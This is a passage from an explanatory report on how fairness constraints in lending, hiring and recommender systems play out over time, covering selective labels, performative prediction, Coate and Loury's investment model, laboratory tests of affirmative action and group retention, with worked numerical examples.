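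In the model, equal opportunity gives both groups the same q₁, and therefore the same f₁, the share of qualified people who stay qualified. Any gap must therefore come from f₀, the share of unqualified people who become qualified. The groups' values of f₀ differ by (T₀₁ − T₀₀) times the difference in q₀. If T₀₁ is 10%, the same as T₀₀, there is no gap. As T₀₁ rises, it matters more that the lender accepts fewer unqualified Black applicants than unqualified white ones.

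This explains why a gap opens, but not why it can be wider than under the unconstrained policy. A binding constraint always moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. With a leg-up effect, the gap can widen only if the constraint raises the threshold for Black applicants above the one an unconstrained lender would choose at the same repayment rates. The fixed curves make this possible. In the original data, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* notes, Black and white borrowers with the same score had very similar chances of repaying. If the Black repayment rate rose to the white one while the curves stayed the same, a Black applicant's odds of repaying would be about six times those of a white applicant with the same score. An unconstrained lender that knew this would favour Black applicants at any given score. It could accept a larger share of good Black borrowers than of good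 white ones, and equal opportunity would then require it to raise the threshold for Black applicants and lower it for white applicants.

Real credit scores would probably rise as more people in a group became able to repay. The widening may therefore partly result from the fixed curves, and treating it as a forecast for actual lending would be risky.

### When the lender underestimates a group

So far, we have assumed that the bank knows exactly what each score means in each group. Liu and colleagues prove that if a bank systematically underestimates group B's scores, it accepts fewer people from group B than a well-informed bank would, both without a constraint and under demographic parity. The same holds under equal opportunity if the errors also lead the bank to underestimate the share of qualified people it accepts.

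In the first group B from the one-round examples, 30 people have ρ = 0.9, 20 have ρ = 0.75 and 50 have ρ = 0.4, and the bank breaks even at ρ = 0.8. Suppose the bank mistakes half of the people with ρ = 0.9 for people with ρ = 0.75.

| The bank's knowledge | People accepted without a constraint | Change in the group's mean score | Acceptance rates that would do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | +15.75 | 30% to 56% |
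| Underestimates 15 people | 15 | +7.9 | 15% to 69% |

The range in which a constraint helps is now about twice as wide, partly because the unconstrained policy is worse and so easier to improve on, and partly because the next people the bank would accept include 15 excellent borrowers. But the constraint can still overshoot. The group's mean score still falls once the bank accepts more than 82.5% of the group, because that threshold depends on who actually repays, not on what the bank believes.

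Underestimation also affects whether a constraint works as intended. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) examines whether rules that satisfy a constraint on biased data also satisfy it on the true data. Demographic parity still holds on the true data because it counts acceptances regardless of who is qualified, but equal opportunity may not. Suppose 50 people in group B are qualified, but the bank's records wrongly list 10 of them, all low scorers, as unqualified. If the bank accepts 32 of the other 40 and none of those 10, its recorded acceptance rate for qualified people in group B is 80%, which might match group A's. The true rate is 32 out of 50, or 64%.

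### Seeing only the outcomes of accepted people

When a bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, the mistake is hard to correct because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This problem is called selective labels. Overestimation is easier to correct because the bank soon sees more defaults than it predicted.

Retraining on recent data can therefore undo progress. Suppose a bank has lowered group B's threshold to 600 to satisfy equal opportunity. In a recession, only 70% of group B borrowers with that score repay, so the bank updates its model and stops lending to them. A year later, 85% of them would repay again, but the bank's newest data contain no loans to group B applicants with that score, so it has no evidence that it should resume lending to them.

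The bank may still look fair if it checks equal opportunity only among people whose outcomes it knows. It will find that it accepted 100% of the qualified people in both groups, because everyone in its data was accepted. Filling in the missing outcomes with the model's predictions can also overstate the rate. Suppose the bank accepts 60 qualified people from group B and rejects another 40, but its model predicts that only 10 of those 40 would have repaid. The bank then reports a rate of 60 out of 70 (86%), when the true rate is 60%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* splits true fairness into the fairness the decision-maker can observe and the bias in its predictions of the missing outcomes.

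This suggests a benefit of fairness constraints that is missing from the models of Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. When a constraint makes a bank lend below its usual threshold, the bank collects data that would show whether the threshold was too high.

### Fair when trained, unfair when deployed

Even complete records can be misleading, because decisions change the recorded outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that a model can satisfy a fairness criterion on its training data and violate it after deployment, even when the applicants are the same.

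In one of their examples, a model predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners, and loan officers can use the prediction as they see fit. In group A, 80% of applicants have a high income, compared with 60% in group B. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants become homeowners, and a loan multiplies the odds by 10. The model uses only income, so in the training data its predictions are equally reliable in both groups.

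Loan officers then start approving more group B applicants whom the model expects not to become homeowners, as a form of affirmative action. With the parameters that Mishler and Dalmasso chose, the effect on these low-income applicants is as follows:

| | Approval rate | Share who become homeowners | Negative predictions that prove correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, and group B before the change | 30% | 45% | 55% |
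| Group B after the change | 90% | 76% | 24% |

By this measure, the model has become much less fair to group B, and less accurate too, because many more people in group B now own homes. An auditor who demanded equally reliable predictions could object to the policy that produced this improvement.

Mishler and Dalmasso prove that predictions satisfying demographic parity still satisfy it after this kind of change, because they depend only on the applicants' characteristics, which stay the same. Error rates and the reliability of predictions also depend on outcomes, so they can shift, and the shift can be larger the more the model influences decisions. The result for demographic parity holds only while the applicants don't change. If loans alter people's scores by the next round, as in the models above, a fixed threshold that once accepted both groups at equal rates may stop doing so.

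They recommend defining fairness by what would happen under one fixed decision, such as whether an applicant would become a homeowner without a loan. That outcome doesn't depend on the approval rate. But the lender observes it only for people who didn't get a loan and has to estimate it for everyone else. The estimate will be wrong if loan officers acted on information that the records lack. The proposal also assumes that earlier decisions haven't changed what people could achieve, and the leg-up and lack-of-motivation effects violate that assumption.

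### Retraining when decisions change people and hide outcomes

Mishler and Dalmasso's example is a case of performative prediction, where a model's predictions influence the outcomes it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. The usual response is to retrain the model repeatedly on the population its predictions have changed. Under certain conditions, this leads to a stable model, one that retraining no longer changes.

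*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the process can fail if the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. In the paper's proof, 90% of applicants have a low score, 10% have a high score, and all of them would repay. The model can learn only how much better high scorers are than low scorers. With complete data, it would find no difference, and the lender would accept everyone. But if the lender starts out favouring high scorers even slightly, it accepts only them and so sees only them repay. Retraining then makes the model favour high scorers as strongly as it can, and the lender keeps rejecting the other 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. If most of the low scorers belonged to group B, the retrained model would look like solid evidence that the group's members were worse borrowers.

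The population in this example never changes, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure. A more flexible model could have learned that every approved applicant repaid, but it would still have had no evidence about rejected applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving rejected applicants a range of plausible repayment probabilities and training the model against the worst case in that range. They narrow the range by assuming that people with similar scores have similar chances of repaying, so a rejected applicant's chance can't be very different from that of an accepted applicant who scored slightly higher.

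They tested this in a lending simulation based on the 2003 credit data, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each and a penalty for differences in average predictions between Black and white applicants. The penalty, a stand-in for demographic parity, doesn't depend on outcomes, so the missing data don't distort it directly. By the end, the average range for rejected applicants had narrowed to between 16% and 24%. Of the methods compared, including retraining on accepted applicants alone, this one came closest to the stable model that a lender with complete data would reach. But a stable model can be far from the best one.

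To set the range, the lender must know how quickly the chance of repaying can change as the score falls. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a lender with a strict threshold can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. In an additional experiment, they estimated this rate by accepting a small number of applicants at random. A real lender could do the same, though it would have some extra defaults. It would also find out whether it had been underestimating group B.

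## How easier or harder standards change the incentive to invest in skills

In the models so far, people's qualifications mostly change after a decision. Coate and Loury instead have workers decide whether to acquire a skill before any employer has assessed them. Employers then see each worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker is qualified, and decide whom to accept for a better-paid job. Everyone wants that job, qualified or not. A worker therefore invests in the skill only if

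cost of investing < wage gain × (chance of acceptance if qualified − chance if unqualified).

Someone who is sure to be accepted has no reason to invest, and neither does someone who is sure to be rejected.

Suppose that the cost varies between people and is spread evenly between zero and the wage gain. The share who invest then equals the difference between the two chances. Here are three standards for a test with four possible results:

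| Standard | Results accepted | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Share who invest | Share of all workers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Excellent | 10% | 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Moderate | Excellent, good | 70% | 20% | 50% | 45% |
| Lax | Excellent, good, fair | 95% | 75% | 20% | 79% |

Loosening a strict standard to a moderate one raises investment in skills from 9% to 50%, but loosening it further lowers investment to 20%. The model of Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of probabilities for the lack-of-motivation effect. Here, loosening the standard can make the same people more or less motivated, depending on where it starts.

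### How beliefs confirm themselves

Employers choose their standards according to how many people they believe are qualified. Suppose an employer gains 3 units from accepting a qualified worker and loses 2 from accepting an unqualified one, so it breaks even when a worker has a 40% chance of being qualified. If it believes 50% of group A is qualified, it estimates that a group A worker with a good result has a 76% chance of being qualified and one with a fair result has a 31% chance. It therefore sets the moderate standard, and 50% of group A invests.

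If the employer believes that only 9% of group B is qualified, the same good test result implies a 24% chance that a member of the group is qualified. Only an excellent result, which implies a 50% chance, clears the break-even point. So the employer sets the strict standard, and 9% of group B invests in skills. The employer's beliefs about both groups are correct, although the groups have the same costs and take the same test.

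No single employer can break this pattern, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. If all employers applied the moderate standard to both groups, group B would catch up in one step. But a regulator would need to see everything employers consider when they assess a worker to enforce that. Coate and Loury therefore study demographic parity, which a regulator can check from outcomes alone.

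Group A loses nothing in this model if employers come to think better of group B. But Fang and Moro describe other models of self-fulfilling beliefs in which the groups specialise in complementary jobs, so their interests conflict over affirmative action.

### When equal acceptance closes the gap

Suppose group A makes up 90% of workers and the employer must now accept 45% of each group. It keeps the moderate standard for group A. In group B, where it still expects only 9% to be qualified, it has to accept everyone with an excellent or good result and about two fifths of those with a fair one. This standard is somewhat too lenient to maximise investment, but it encourages far more than the strict one did. Group B's qualification rate rises to 38% after one round and 46% after two, then approaches 50%.

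As the rate rises, the employer needs to accept fewer people with fair results. Eventually it uses the moderate standard for both groups, and would do so even without the constraint. Later researchers call this the benign outcome.

Coate and Loury prove that the groups must end up equal if a stricter standard always reduces the share of a group that employers accept, even after people adjust their investment. Under this condition, two groups with the same acceptance rate must face the same standard, so they also invest at the same rate. The last column of the table meets this condition.

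The condition can fail because a stricter standard excludes people who would have got in before but may also lead more people to become qualified. Coate and Loury suggest a rule of thumb: parity will eliminate negative beliefs if the test is a poor measure of who has invested, or if the average worker would not find the skill worth acquiring even with the strongest possible incentive. When costs are spread evenly, as they are here, it is enough that no standard leads more than half of the group to invest, or that unqualified people are less than twice as likely as qualified people to get the lowest score.

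Employers could also satisfy the constraint by holding both groups to the strict standard, in which case 9% of each group would be qualified. Coate and Loury acknowledge that employers' beliefs about the two groups could become equal this way, because their opinion of group A falls.

### When lower standards and lower investment sustain each other

A more accurate test and stronger incentives can produce the opposite result. Coate and Loury analyze a special case in which the test result is pass, unclear or fail. Only qualified people can pass and only unqualified people can fail. In the example below, 60% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people get an unclear result, and the employer gains 1 unit from a qualified worker and loses 3 from an unqualified one.

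If employers accept unclear results, a qualified person is certain to be hired and an unqualified person has a 20% chance. That difference of 80 percentage points leads 80% of people to invest in skills. If employers reject unclear results, the chances are 40% and zero, so 40% invest. Either standard can persist, because employers break even when a hire has a 75% chance of being qualified. In a group where 80% are qualified, a person with an unclear result has a 92% chance of being qualified, so employers keep accepting such results. In a group where 40% are qualified, the chance is 67%, so employers keep rejecting them. In this example, 80% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified.

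The employer accepts 84% of group A, so the constraint makes it accept 84% of group B. In group B, 52 of every 100 people pass or get an unclear result, and the employer accepts all of them, plus 32 of the 48 who fail. An unqualified member of group B now has a 73% chance of getting the job. Investing raises that chance by only 27 percentage points, and only 27% of the group invests.

With fewer people qualified, the employer has to accept a larger share of those who fail, which further weakens the incentive to invest in skills. Group B's qualification rate falls from 40% to 27%, then 22%, then 20.5%, and settles at 20%, where the employer accepts three quarters of the people who fail. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Employers correctly believe group B is less skilled, so they lower its standard, which keeps it less skilled.

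Two very different standards can produce the same acceptance rate. If employers accepted everyone with an unclear result but nobody who failed, 84% of the group would get the job. If they also accepted 40% of those who failed, fewer people would invest in skills and only 75% of the group would get the job. If they instead accepted 75% of those who failed, 84% would again get the job.

For this special case, Coate and Loury prove that the patronising outcome is the only stable one if more than half of group A is qualified and group A makes up a large enough share of workers (about 81% in this example). If group B were larger, the employer would rather turn away some people in group A with unclear results than accept so many failures in group B. There is also an equilibrium with both groups at 80%, but it is unstable. If group B started at 79%, it would drift down to 20%.

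The result doesn't depend on a test with three outcomes. Coate and Loury prove that, with smooth distributions of scores and costs, patronising equilibria exist for some wages and profits if group B is small enough and making a lenient standard stricter would increase the share of a group that gets accepted. They don't prove that a population has to end up in one of these equilibria, and other equilibria may exist.

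Lifting the constraint in this example would lead employers to reject unclear results again. Group B's qualification rate would recover from 20% to 40%, but its acceptance rate would fall from 84% to 16%.

The same reasoning applies if the groups differ from the start, for example because worse schools make the skill harder for group B to acquire. A modest move towards equal acceptance rates lowers group B's standard and raises group A's. If both standards were already more lenient than the one that maximises investment, group B invests less and group A more, so the skill gap grows. If both were stricter, the gap shrinks.

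### Paying workers instead of employers

Coate and Loury also compare two subsidies, one paid to employers for each member of group B they accept and one paid to the workers themselves when they get the better job. Neither requires the government to know who has invested.

In the first example, where 9% of group B invests under the strict standard, suppose the government matches the wage gain for anyone in group B who gets the job. This doubles the reward for investing, so 18% invest. Someone in the group with a good test result now has a 41% chance of being qualified, just above the break-even point, so employers adopt the moderate standard. The government can then withdraw the subsidy, because half of the group will invest without it.

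Paying employers to hire from group B makes them lower the standard whether or not workers have improved. A small payment helps if the standard was too strict, but a large one can backfire. For example, a payment of 2 units per worker would cover an employer's whole loss from hiring an unqualified worker, so employers would accept everyone in group B and nobody in the group would have any reason to invest in skills.

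Paying workers a bonus for getting the job loses its advantage if employers accept nobody from group B, because workers with no chance of getting the job won't respond to a bonus of any size. Coate and Loury conclude that a quota seems to be the only way to make progress in that case.

Their model holds wages fixed and assumes that workers know what standard they will face. Both assumptions could matter in practice. A sixteen-year-old may know little about how employers assess applicants, and may respond more to family or teachers than to a small change in the odds of being hired.

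### Testing the disincentive in the laboratory

*Experimenting with affirmative action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested the model with participants as workers and a computer as the employers. The experiment easily reproduced most features of the benign outcome, but the results differed from the patronising outcome when the theory predicted it.

*Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota* (Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, 2013) reports a larger set of tests with 90 students in Melbourne. Every participant played a member of group B. In each round, the computer drew a cost of investing between 0 and 100 points, and the participant decided whether to invest. The better job paid 100 points more than the other. The students played 10 rounds without a quota, 15 with one and 10 after its removal. The instructions never mentioned discrimination or affirmative action, so participants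 noticed only that their chances of getting the better job had changed.

Feltovich and colleagues chose three sets of starting conditions. The theory predicted a benign outcome in one and patronising outcomes in the other two, where the quota would either raise group B's investment a little or reduce it. The table shows average investment before, during and after the quota.

| Case | Predicted | Observed |
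|---|---|---|
| Benign | 10%, 40%, 40% | 45%, 51%, 48% |
| Patronising, some improvement | 10%, 20%, 10% | 41%, 36%, 31% |
| Patronising, worsening | 40%, 20%, 40% | 59%, 46%, 48% |

Participants invested more than the theory predicted in every case. Investment tended to fall as the sessions went on. After allowing for this trend, Feltovich and colleagues found that introducing the quota had no significant effect in the worsening case and increased investment in the other two. The drop from 59% to 46% under the quota in the worsening case may therefore reflect the trend rather than the disincentive.

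Removing the quota raised investment in the worsening case, as predicted, and the increase lasted. In the case with some improvement, investment was predicted to fall after the removal, but it rose for a while. The changes went in the predicted direction more often than not, but the predicted levels were far off.

The adjustment for drift matters a lot here, but it is open to question. It compares behaviour under the quota with a continuation of the trend from the first 10 rounds. That trend might well have flattened out, in which case the adjusted figures understate the damage the quota did.

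If real workers, like the participants, invest more than the theory predicts, affirmative action may improve employers' beliefs about them even where the model predicts it won't. The experiment couldn't test this directly, because the computer kept its original standard in the first 10 rounds regardless of how many people invested. Feltovich and colleagues suspect that some participants invested more simply because something had changed or because they knew someone was watching, so real workers might not do the same.

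### Whether the gains outlast the policy

In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) recruited 268 people for 15 sessions in California and randomly assigned them to play employers or workers. Workers belonged to one of two colour groups, here called A and B. In each round, a worker decided whether to train while the employer, knowing only the worker's group, decided whether to hire.

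Group B had to pay three times as much as group A for training in the first 10 rounds, and the same amount for the rest of the session. An employer gained 400 tokens by hiring a trained worker and lost 800 by hiring an untrained one, compared with hiring nobody, so hiring was worthwhile if the worker had at least a two-thirds chance of being trained. Everyone could see both groups' past training and hiring rates.

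Because of the initial difference, employers still hired group A more often over the next 10 rounds, when costs were equal. Dianat and colleagues then paid employers a subsidy for hiring members of group B, and later withdrew it. The table shows the hiring rates for group A, then group B, starting from the rounds with equal costs.

| Subsidy | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 89%, 52% | 73%, 70% | 72%, 42% |
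| 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 90%, 54% | 72%, 86% | 78%, 52% |
| 200 tokens for 20 rounds | 83%, 63% | 69%, 85% | 71%, 63% |

All three subsidies largely eliminated discrimination against group B while they lasted, but the gains in hiring disappeared afterwards. The 900-token subsidy made hiring group B profitable whatever the worker did. It was as strong as the disadvantage that had caused the discrimination and lasted just as long, but it didn't end the discrimination permanently.

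Dianat and colleagues conclude that the longer subsidy had somewhat more lasting effects, but it too left group B with no lasting gain over its own starting level. The hiring gap shrank from 20 percentage points before the subsidy to 8 afterwards because employers hired fewer people from group A. Group B's hiring rate only returned to its original 63%, and the share of the group that trained fell from 75% before the subsidy to 67% afterwards.

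An earlier draft gives a little more support to the longer policy. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) used employers' stated beliefs to calculate which worker they would pick if they had to choose between one from each group. After the longer subsidy, 25% would have picked the worker from group B, up from 11% before it. The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the calculation left out three sessions with little initial discrimination.

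The 2021 paper attributes the reversal to beliefs that change more slowly than actions. During the two shorter subsidies, employers' own estimates would have justified hiring group B without the payment in only 42% and 47% of cases, compared with 67% during the longer one. However, group B's training rate rose to only 65% and 69% during the shorter subsidies, close to the two-thirds level at which an employer breaks even. Even employers with accurate beliefs would have had little reason to keep hiring group B after the payments stopped.

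Workers in this experiment gained the most from training when they were certain to be hired, whereas in Coate and Loury's model that certainty removes the incentive to train. The experiment therefore doesn't test the patronising outcome, but it does show that a temporary policy can fail even without that disincentive. Ten or twenty rounds in an hour may also be too short to represent a policy that lasts a generation, during which new employers and workers would arrive with different expectations.

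### One rule for both groups or separate rules

An algorithm can use many pieces of information instead of one test score, and the same information may mean different things in different groups. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to this setting. People again invest if the cost is less than the reward times the amount by which investing raises their chance of acceptance. The institution retrains its rule after each round to maximise its own gain.

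In one of their settings, a single score perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people within each group, but the cutoff differs between groups. For example, a test might underrate group B, so that its qualified members score above 40, while group A's score above 70. The groups are the same size, and a college gains as much from a qualified student as it loses from an unqualified one. People's costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a place at the college is worth 0.6 to them.

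| Threshold | Group A invests | Group B invests |
|---|---|---|
| 70 for both | 60% | 30% |
| 40 for both | 34% | 60% |
| 70 for A, 40 for B | 60% | 60% |

Either shared threshold can persist once the college adopts it. At 70, the college rejects half of the qualified people in group B, so fewer people in that group invest in skills. Lowering the threshold by 10 points would admit about 5 qualified people from every 100 in group B, but also about 6 unqualified people from every 100 in group A, so the college stays at 70. If it had started at 40, with group B already well qualified, it would have stayed there.

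Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that separate rules are at least as good for every group as a shared rule if, within each group, some rule can identify qualified people perfectly. The last row is an example. They also study a case in which neither group has a built-in disadvantage, but the institution has to look at different combinations of features to recognise qualified people in each. A shared rule still ends up favouring one group. An equal outcome exists, but any small error moves the population away from it. If the institution loses more by accepting an unqualified person than it gains by accepting a qualified one, the rule instead keeps switching which group it favours.

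Separate rules can do harm when no perfect rule exists even within a group. Coate and Loury's employers already use separate standards, which keeps group B at 9% in the first example. With two groups of equal size, an employer that had to use one threshold for everyone would choose the moderate standard, and group B's investment would immediately rise to 50%. Allowing separate rules would remove that benefit. A regulator can also enforce a common threshold more easily on an algorithm than on a human manager, because it can inspect the algorithm's rule directly.

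The alternative is to make qualifications cheaper to acquire, for example by subsidising tuition. Liu, Wilson and colleagues find that this raises the disadvantaged group's long-run qualification rate whether or not a perfect decision rule exists. They distinguish tuition subsidies from subsidies for test preparation, which may raise scores without making anyone better qualified.

Their subsidy can also lead group A to invest less if the shared rule shifts to suit group B. When group B's costs are high enough, the rule always ends up suited to group A, but lowering those costs can make this shift possible. Separate rules avoid this conflict between the groups if they are accurate, but subsidies are safer if the rules are inaccurate, so a policymaker choosing between them would want to know how well the institution can recognise qualified people in each group.

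### Copying successful peers

People may imitate whoever is doing well in their own group rather than calculate the return on a skill, as Reilly Raab and Yang Liu assume in *Unintended Selection* (2021). In their model, a lender retrains one classifier on the whole population, and the groups differ only in their initial qualification rates. Raab and Liu show that this gap can persist indefinitely.

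Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and that at the lender's current threshold, qualified and unqualified people do equally well after the cost of qualifying. If people decide whether to qualify by imitation, nobody has a reason to copy anyone else, so the groups stay at 70% and 30%. Under Coate and Loury's assumptions, the same threshold would have given both groups the same incentive and brought them to the same level.

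Raab and Liu propose a remedy based on feedback control, the principle behind a thermostat. The decision-maker monitors the gap in qualification rates and uses it to set the next correction. In their simulations, this could eliminate the gap permanently. The decision-maker must treat the groups differently while the gap remains, which may face the same legal objections as separate thresholds. It also needs to measure qualification rates accurately, including among the people it rejects.

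### Choosing a standard for the incentive it creates

The employers and lenders above choose their standards to make a profit. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* instead considers a society that chooses how much evidence to require before incarcerating someone, with the aim of minimising crime. People in different groups have different alternatives to crime, such as access to legal jobs. They are deterred by the difference between their chance of punishment if they are guilty and their chance if they are innocent.

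If evidence is equally informative in both groups, the same standard maximises the difference between the shares of guilty and innocent people punished in each group, even if the groups offend at different rates. If the three standards in the first table are used to decide whom to punish, the moderate one punishes 70% of guilty people and 20% of innocent people, a difference of 50 points. The differences for the other two are 9 and 20 points. Applying the moderate standard to everyone gives both groups the same rates of wrongful punishment and wrongful release. The paper concludes that equalising both error rates is consistent with minimising crime, while other popular fairness criteria are not.

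A court that used each group's crime rate as evidence would deter less crime. Suppose it punished anyone who was more likely than not to be guilty. In a group where half of the people offend, it would use the moderate standard. In a group where 20% offend, it would need stronger evidence, so it would use the strict standard, and the deterrent would fall from 50 points to 9. To deter crime in both groups, the court has to ignore information that would make individual verdicts more accurate. But minimising crime is a narrow goal, and few people would accept a standard that punished a fifth of the innocent.

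Equal opportunity doesn't guarantee equal incentives to invest in skills, because it equalises the chance of acceptance only for qualified people. If an employer accepts 70% of qualified people in both groups, but 20% of unqualified people in group A and 40% in group B, becoming qualified raises the chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points in group A and 30 in group B. If investment costs in both groups are spread evenly between zero and the value of being accepted, 50% of group A and 30% of group B will invest. Equalising the acceptance rates for unqualified people as well removes this difference.

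Equal error rates conflict with another common criterion, that a positive decision should be equally reliable in both groups. Under the moderate standard, 78% of the people accepted are qualified in a group where half of all members are, but only 47% in a group where a fifth are. As with the imperfect scores described earlier, the conflict arises because the qualification rates differ, but those rates can change if people respond to incentives. In Coate and Loury's model, two groups with the same costs of investing and the same chances of acceptance will invest at the same rate, so the conflict disappears. If one group faces higher costs, the conflict will remain until those costs fall.

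## Who keeps applying: constraints that retain or drive away a group

Decisions can change who is in the pool even if they don't change anyone's qualifications. People who are served badly may leave. A system retrained on those who remain has less data on the group that left, and will probably serve it worse. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes this loop using the example of speech recognition, which makes more errors with minority accents. More data is lost this way than when a lender rejects applicants, because the lender still has the rejected applications, while people who leave don't apply at all.

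### How differences in leaving add up

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, use a simple model of arrivals and departures:

next size = current size × share who stay + new arrivals.

A group stops growing when as many people leave as arrive, so its size settles at the number of arrivals divided by the share who leave. With 100 arrivals per round, a group that keeps 90% of its members settles at 1,000 people, and one that keeps 80% settles at 500. When retention is high, a difference of only two percentage points can also halve a group's size, since groups that keep 98% and 96% of their members settle at 5,000 and 2,500.

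Fixed arrivals also prevent either group from disappearing, because at least 100 people from each join every round. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give an example without fixed arrivals. A platform has 1,000 users, 505 from group A and 495 from group B. Each round, it recommends something to 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and everyone else leaves. Newcomers replace them in the same proportions as the current users, because people tend to join platforms used by others like them. Group B falls to about 470 users after one round and 263 after ten, and keeps shrinking towards zero. If 100 people from each group joined every round and the leaving rates stayed the same, group A would stabilize at 200 users and group B at 167.

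### When an even start doesn't last

In the simplest example from Hashimoto and colleagues, half of the users want a setting of −1, half want +1, and the system gives everyone the average. The share of a group that stays is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the setting and what the group wants. At a setting of zero, each group keeps 37% of its users. If chance raises one group's share of users to 51%, the average moves 0.02 towards that group, which then keeps 38.3% of its users, while the other keeps 35.3%. In the next round, the larger group's share is 51.1%, and its lead keeps growing.

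They also simulated a classification task with no fairness constraint, in which two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A single rule applied to both groups, and retraining it to minimise the average error favoured whichever group was larger.

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, counting users as lost after 30 days without activity. The platform lost close to half of the users who mostly chose niche music, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. This is some evidence that poor recommendations drove niche listeners away, but not proof, because those listeners may differ in other ways.

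In one model, the niche group eventually leaves if the majority's share of the population exceeds a threshold, but the threshold moves as people come and go. In one simulation with equal groups, the threshold started at 53%, and both groups became more active. It then fell to 49% and the niche group began to leave, which an early evaluation would have missed.

### How a constraint can create the feedback

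As in the one-round lending examples, a constraint that ties the groups' thresholds together makes the decision-maker give more weight to the larger group. If people leave when the decisions suit them badly, the smaller group can shrink, which further reduces its weight and leads more of its members to leave.

Suppose a recruitment service recommends its members for jobs and can tell exactly who is suitable. In group A, 60% are suitable, compared with 40% in group B. Each group gains 100 members per round. The share who leave each round is 10% plus half the group's error rate. An error is overlooking a suitable member or sending an unsuitable one to a pointless interview. Without a constraint, the service makes no errors, and both groups settle at 1,000 members.

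If the service must recommend both groups at the same rate, and group A is slightly larger at first, the service makes the fewest errors by recommending 60% of each group. In group B, this sends 20 unsuitable people out of every 100 to interviews. Group B's leaving rate doubles to 20%, and the group shrinks by half, settling at 500. As group B shrinks relative to group A, the service has even less reason to choose a rate that suits group B.

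Zhang, Khalili and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that whenever a group's share of the population rises, decisions shift in its favour, so more of its members stay and fewer of the other group's members do. If the groups start in proportion to their arrivals, any initial difference in retention then grows every round. With fixed score distributions, the thresholds and the ratio between the groups gradually settle.

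They show that this happens under three constraints: a common threshold, demographic parity, and equal acceptance of unqualified people. They call the last one equal opportunity, and note that the analysis is essentially the same for equal acceptance of qualified people. The result holds whether people leave over errors or because the decision-maker accepts too many unqualified members of their group relative to qualified ones.

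The gap can grow even faster if decisions also change people's scores. In one version of the model, members work to improve their scores when the decisions increasingly disadvantage them. The decision-maker then moves both thresholds further in the direction that already suited the growing group. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues prove this only for cases where scores change slowly compared with the thresholds.

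In the main simulations, the group that shrank as a share of the population had more qualified members, 60% against 40%. But its scores separated qualified from unqualified people less clearly, so the decision-maker made more errors with it. Under all three constraints, it ended up as a small minority, even in some cases where it had more new arrivals. The gap grew when the decision-maker had to learn from the people who remained.

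### Matching the constraint to the reason for leaving

In these simulations, a fourth constraint, equal error rates, kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals, because errors made people leave. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues conclude that a fairness constraint should match whatever drives departures. This is right if the aim is to remove the whole difference in retention, but a constraint can narrow that difference a good deal without matching the cause exactly.

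For example, suppose half of the rejected applicants in the loan pool from the start of this report leave each round, 100 new people join each group, and the mix of scores stays the same.

| Policy | Rejected (A, B) | Leave each round (A, B) | Eventual size (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 30%, 70% | 15%, 35% | 667, 286 |
| Equal opportunity | 30%, 35% | 15%, 17.5% | 667, 571 |
| Demographic parity | 30%, 30% | 15%, 15% | 667, 667 |

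Equal opportunity doesn't equalise rejections, but it still doubles the eventual size of group B. If people instead left because of errors, both defaults and wrongful rejections, neither constraint would help. The error rate in this pool is 22% for group A and 31% for group B under all three policies, because the extra borrowers are as likely to default as to repay.

Matching the constraint to the cause can also mean levelling down. Suppose the recruitment service can't tell perfectly who is suitable, and the lowest error rates it can achieve are 5% for group A and 15% for group B. Group A then settles at 800 and group B at 571. To equalise the error rates, the service would have to make more mistakes with group A, which would shrink to 571 while group B gained nobody. The groups would be the same size, but the service would do better to collect more data on group B.

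People may also join for one reason and leave for another. If 80% of potential newcomers from group A join and 10% of its members leave each round, the group settles at 800 members for every 100 potential newcomers each round. Group B would reach the same size if only 40% joined but 5% left. Here, equalising either rate alone would make the groups unequal. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues also simulated a case in which qualified and unqualified people each reacted only to the errors that affected them, and none of the four constraints kept the groups in proportion.

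Sometimes a guaranteed minimum is enough to keep a group from leaving. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform whose creators tend to leave if they receive less than 10% of recommendations. One creator appeals mainly to 10 of the 210 users and therefore gets under 5%. If this creator leaves, those 10 users are left with content they value at 0.2 instead of 0.9. Guaranteeing every creator 10% would prevent this, but would also promote a creator whom hardly anyone likes. A minimum that depends on how many users value a creator's work avoids that problem.

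### Applicants who give up after unjust denials

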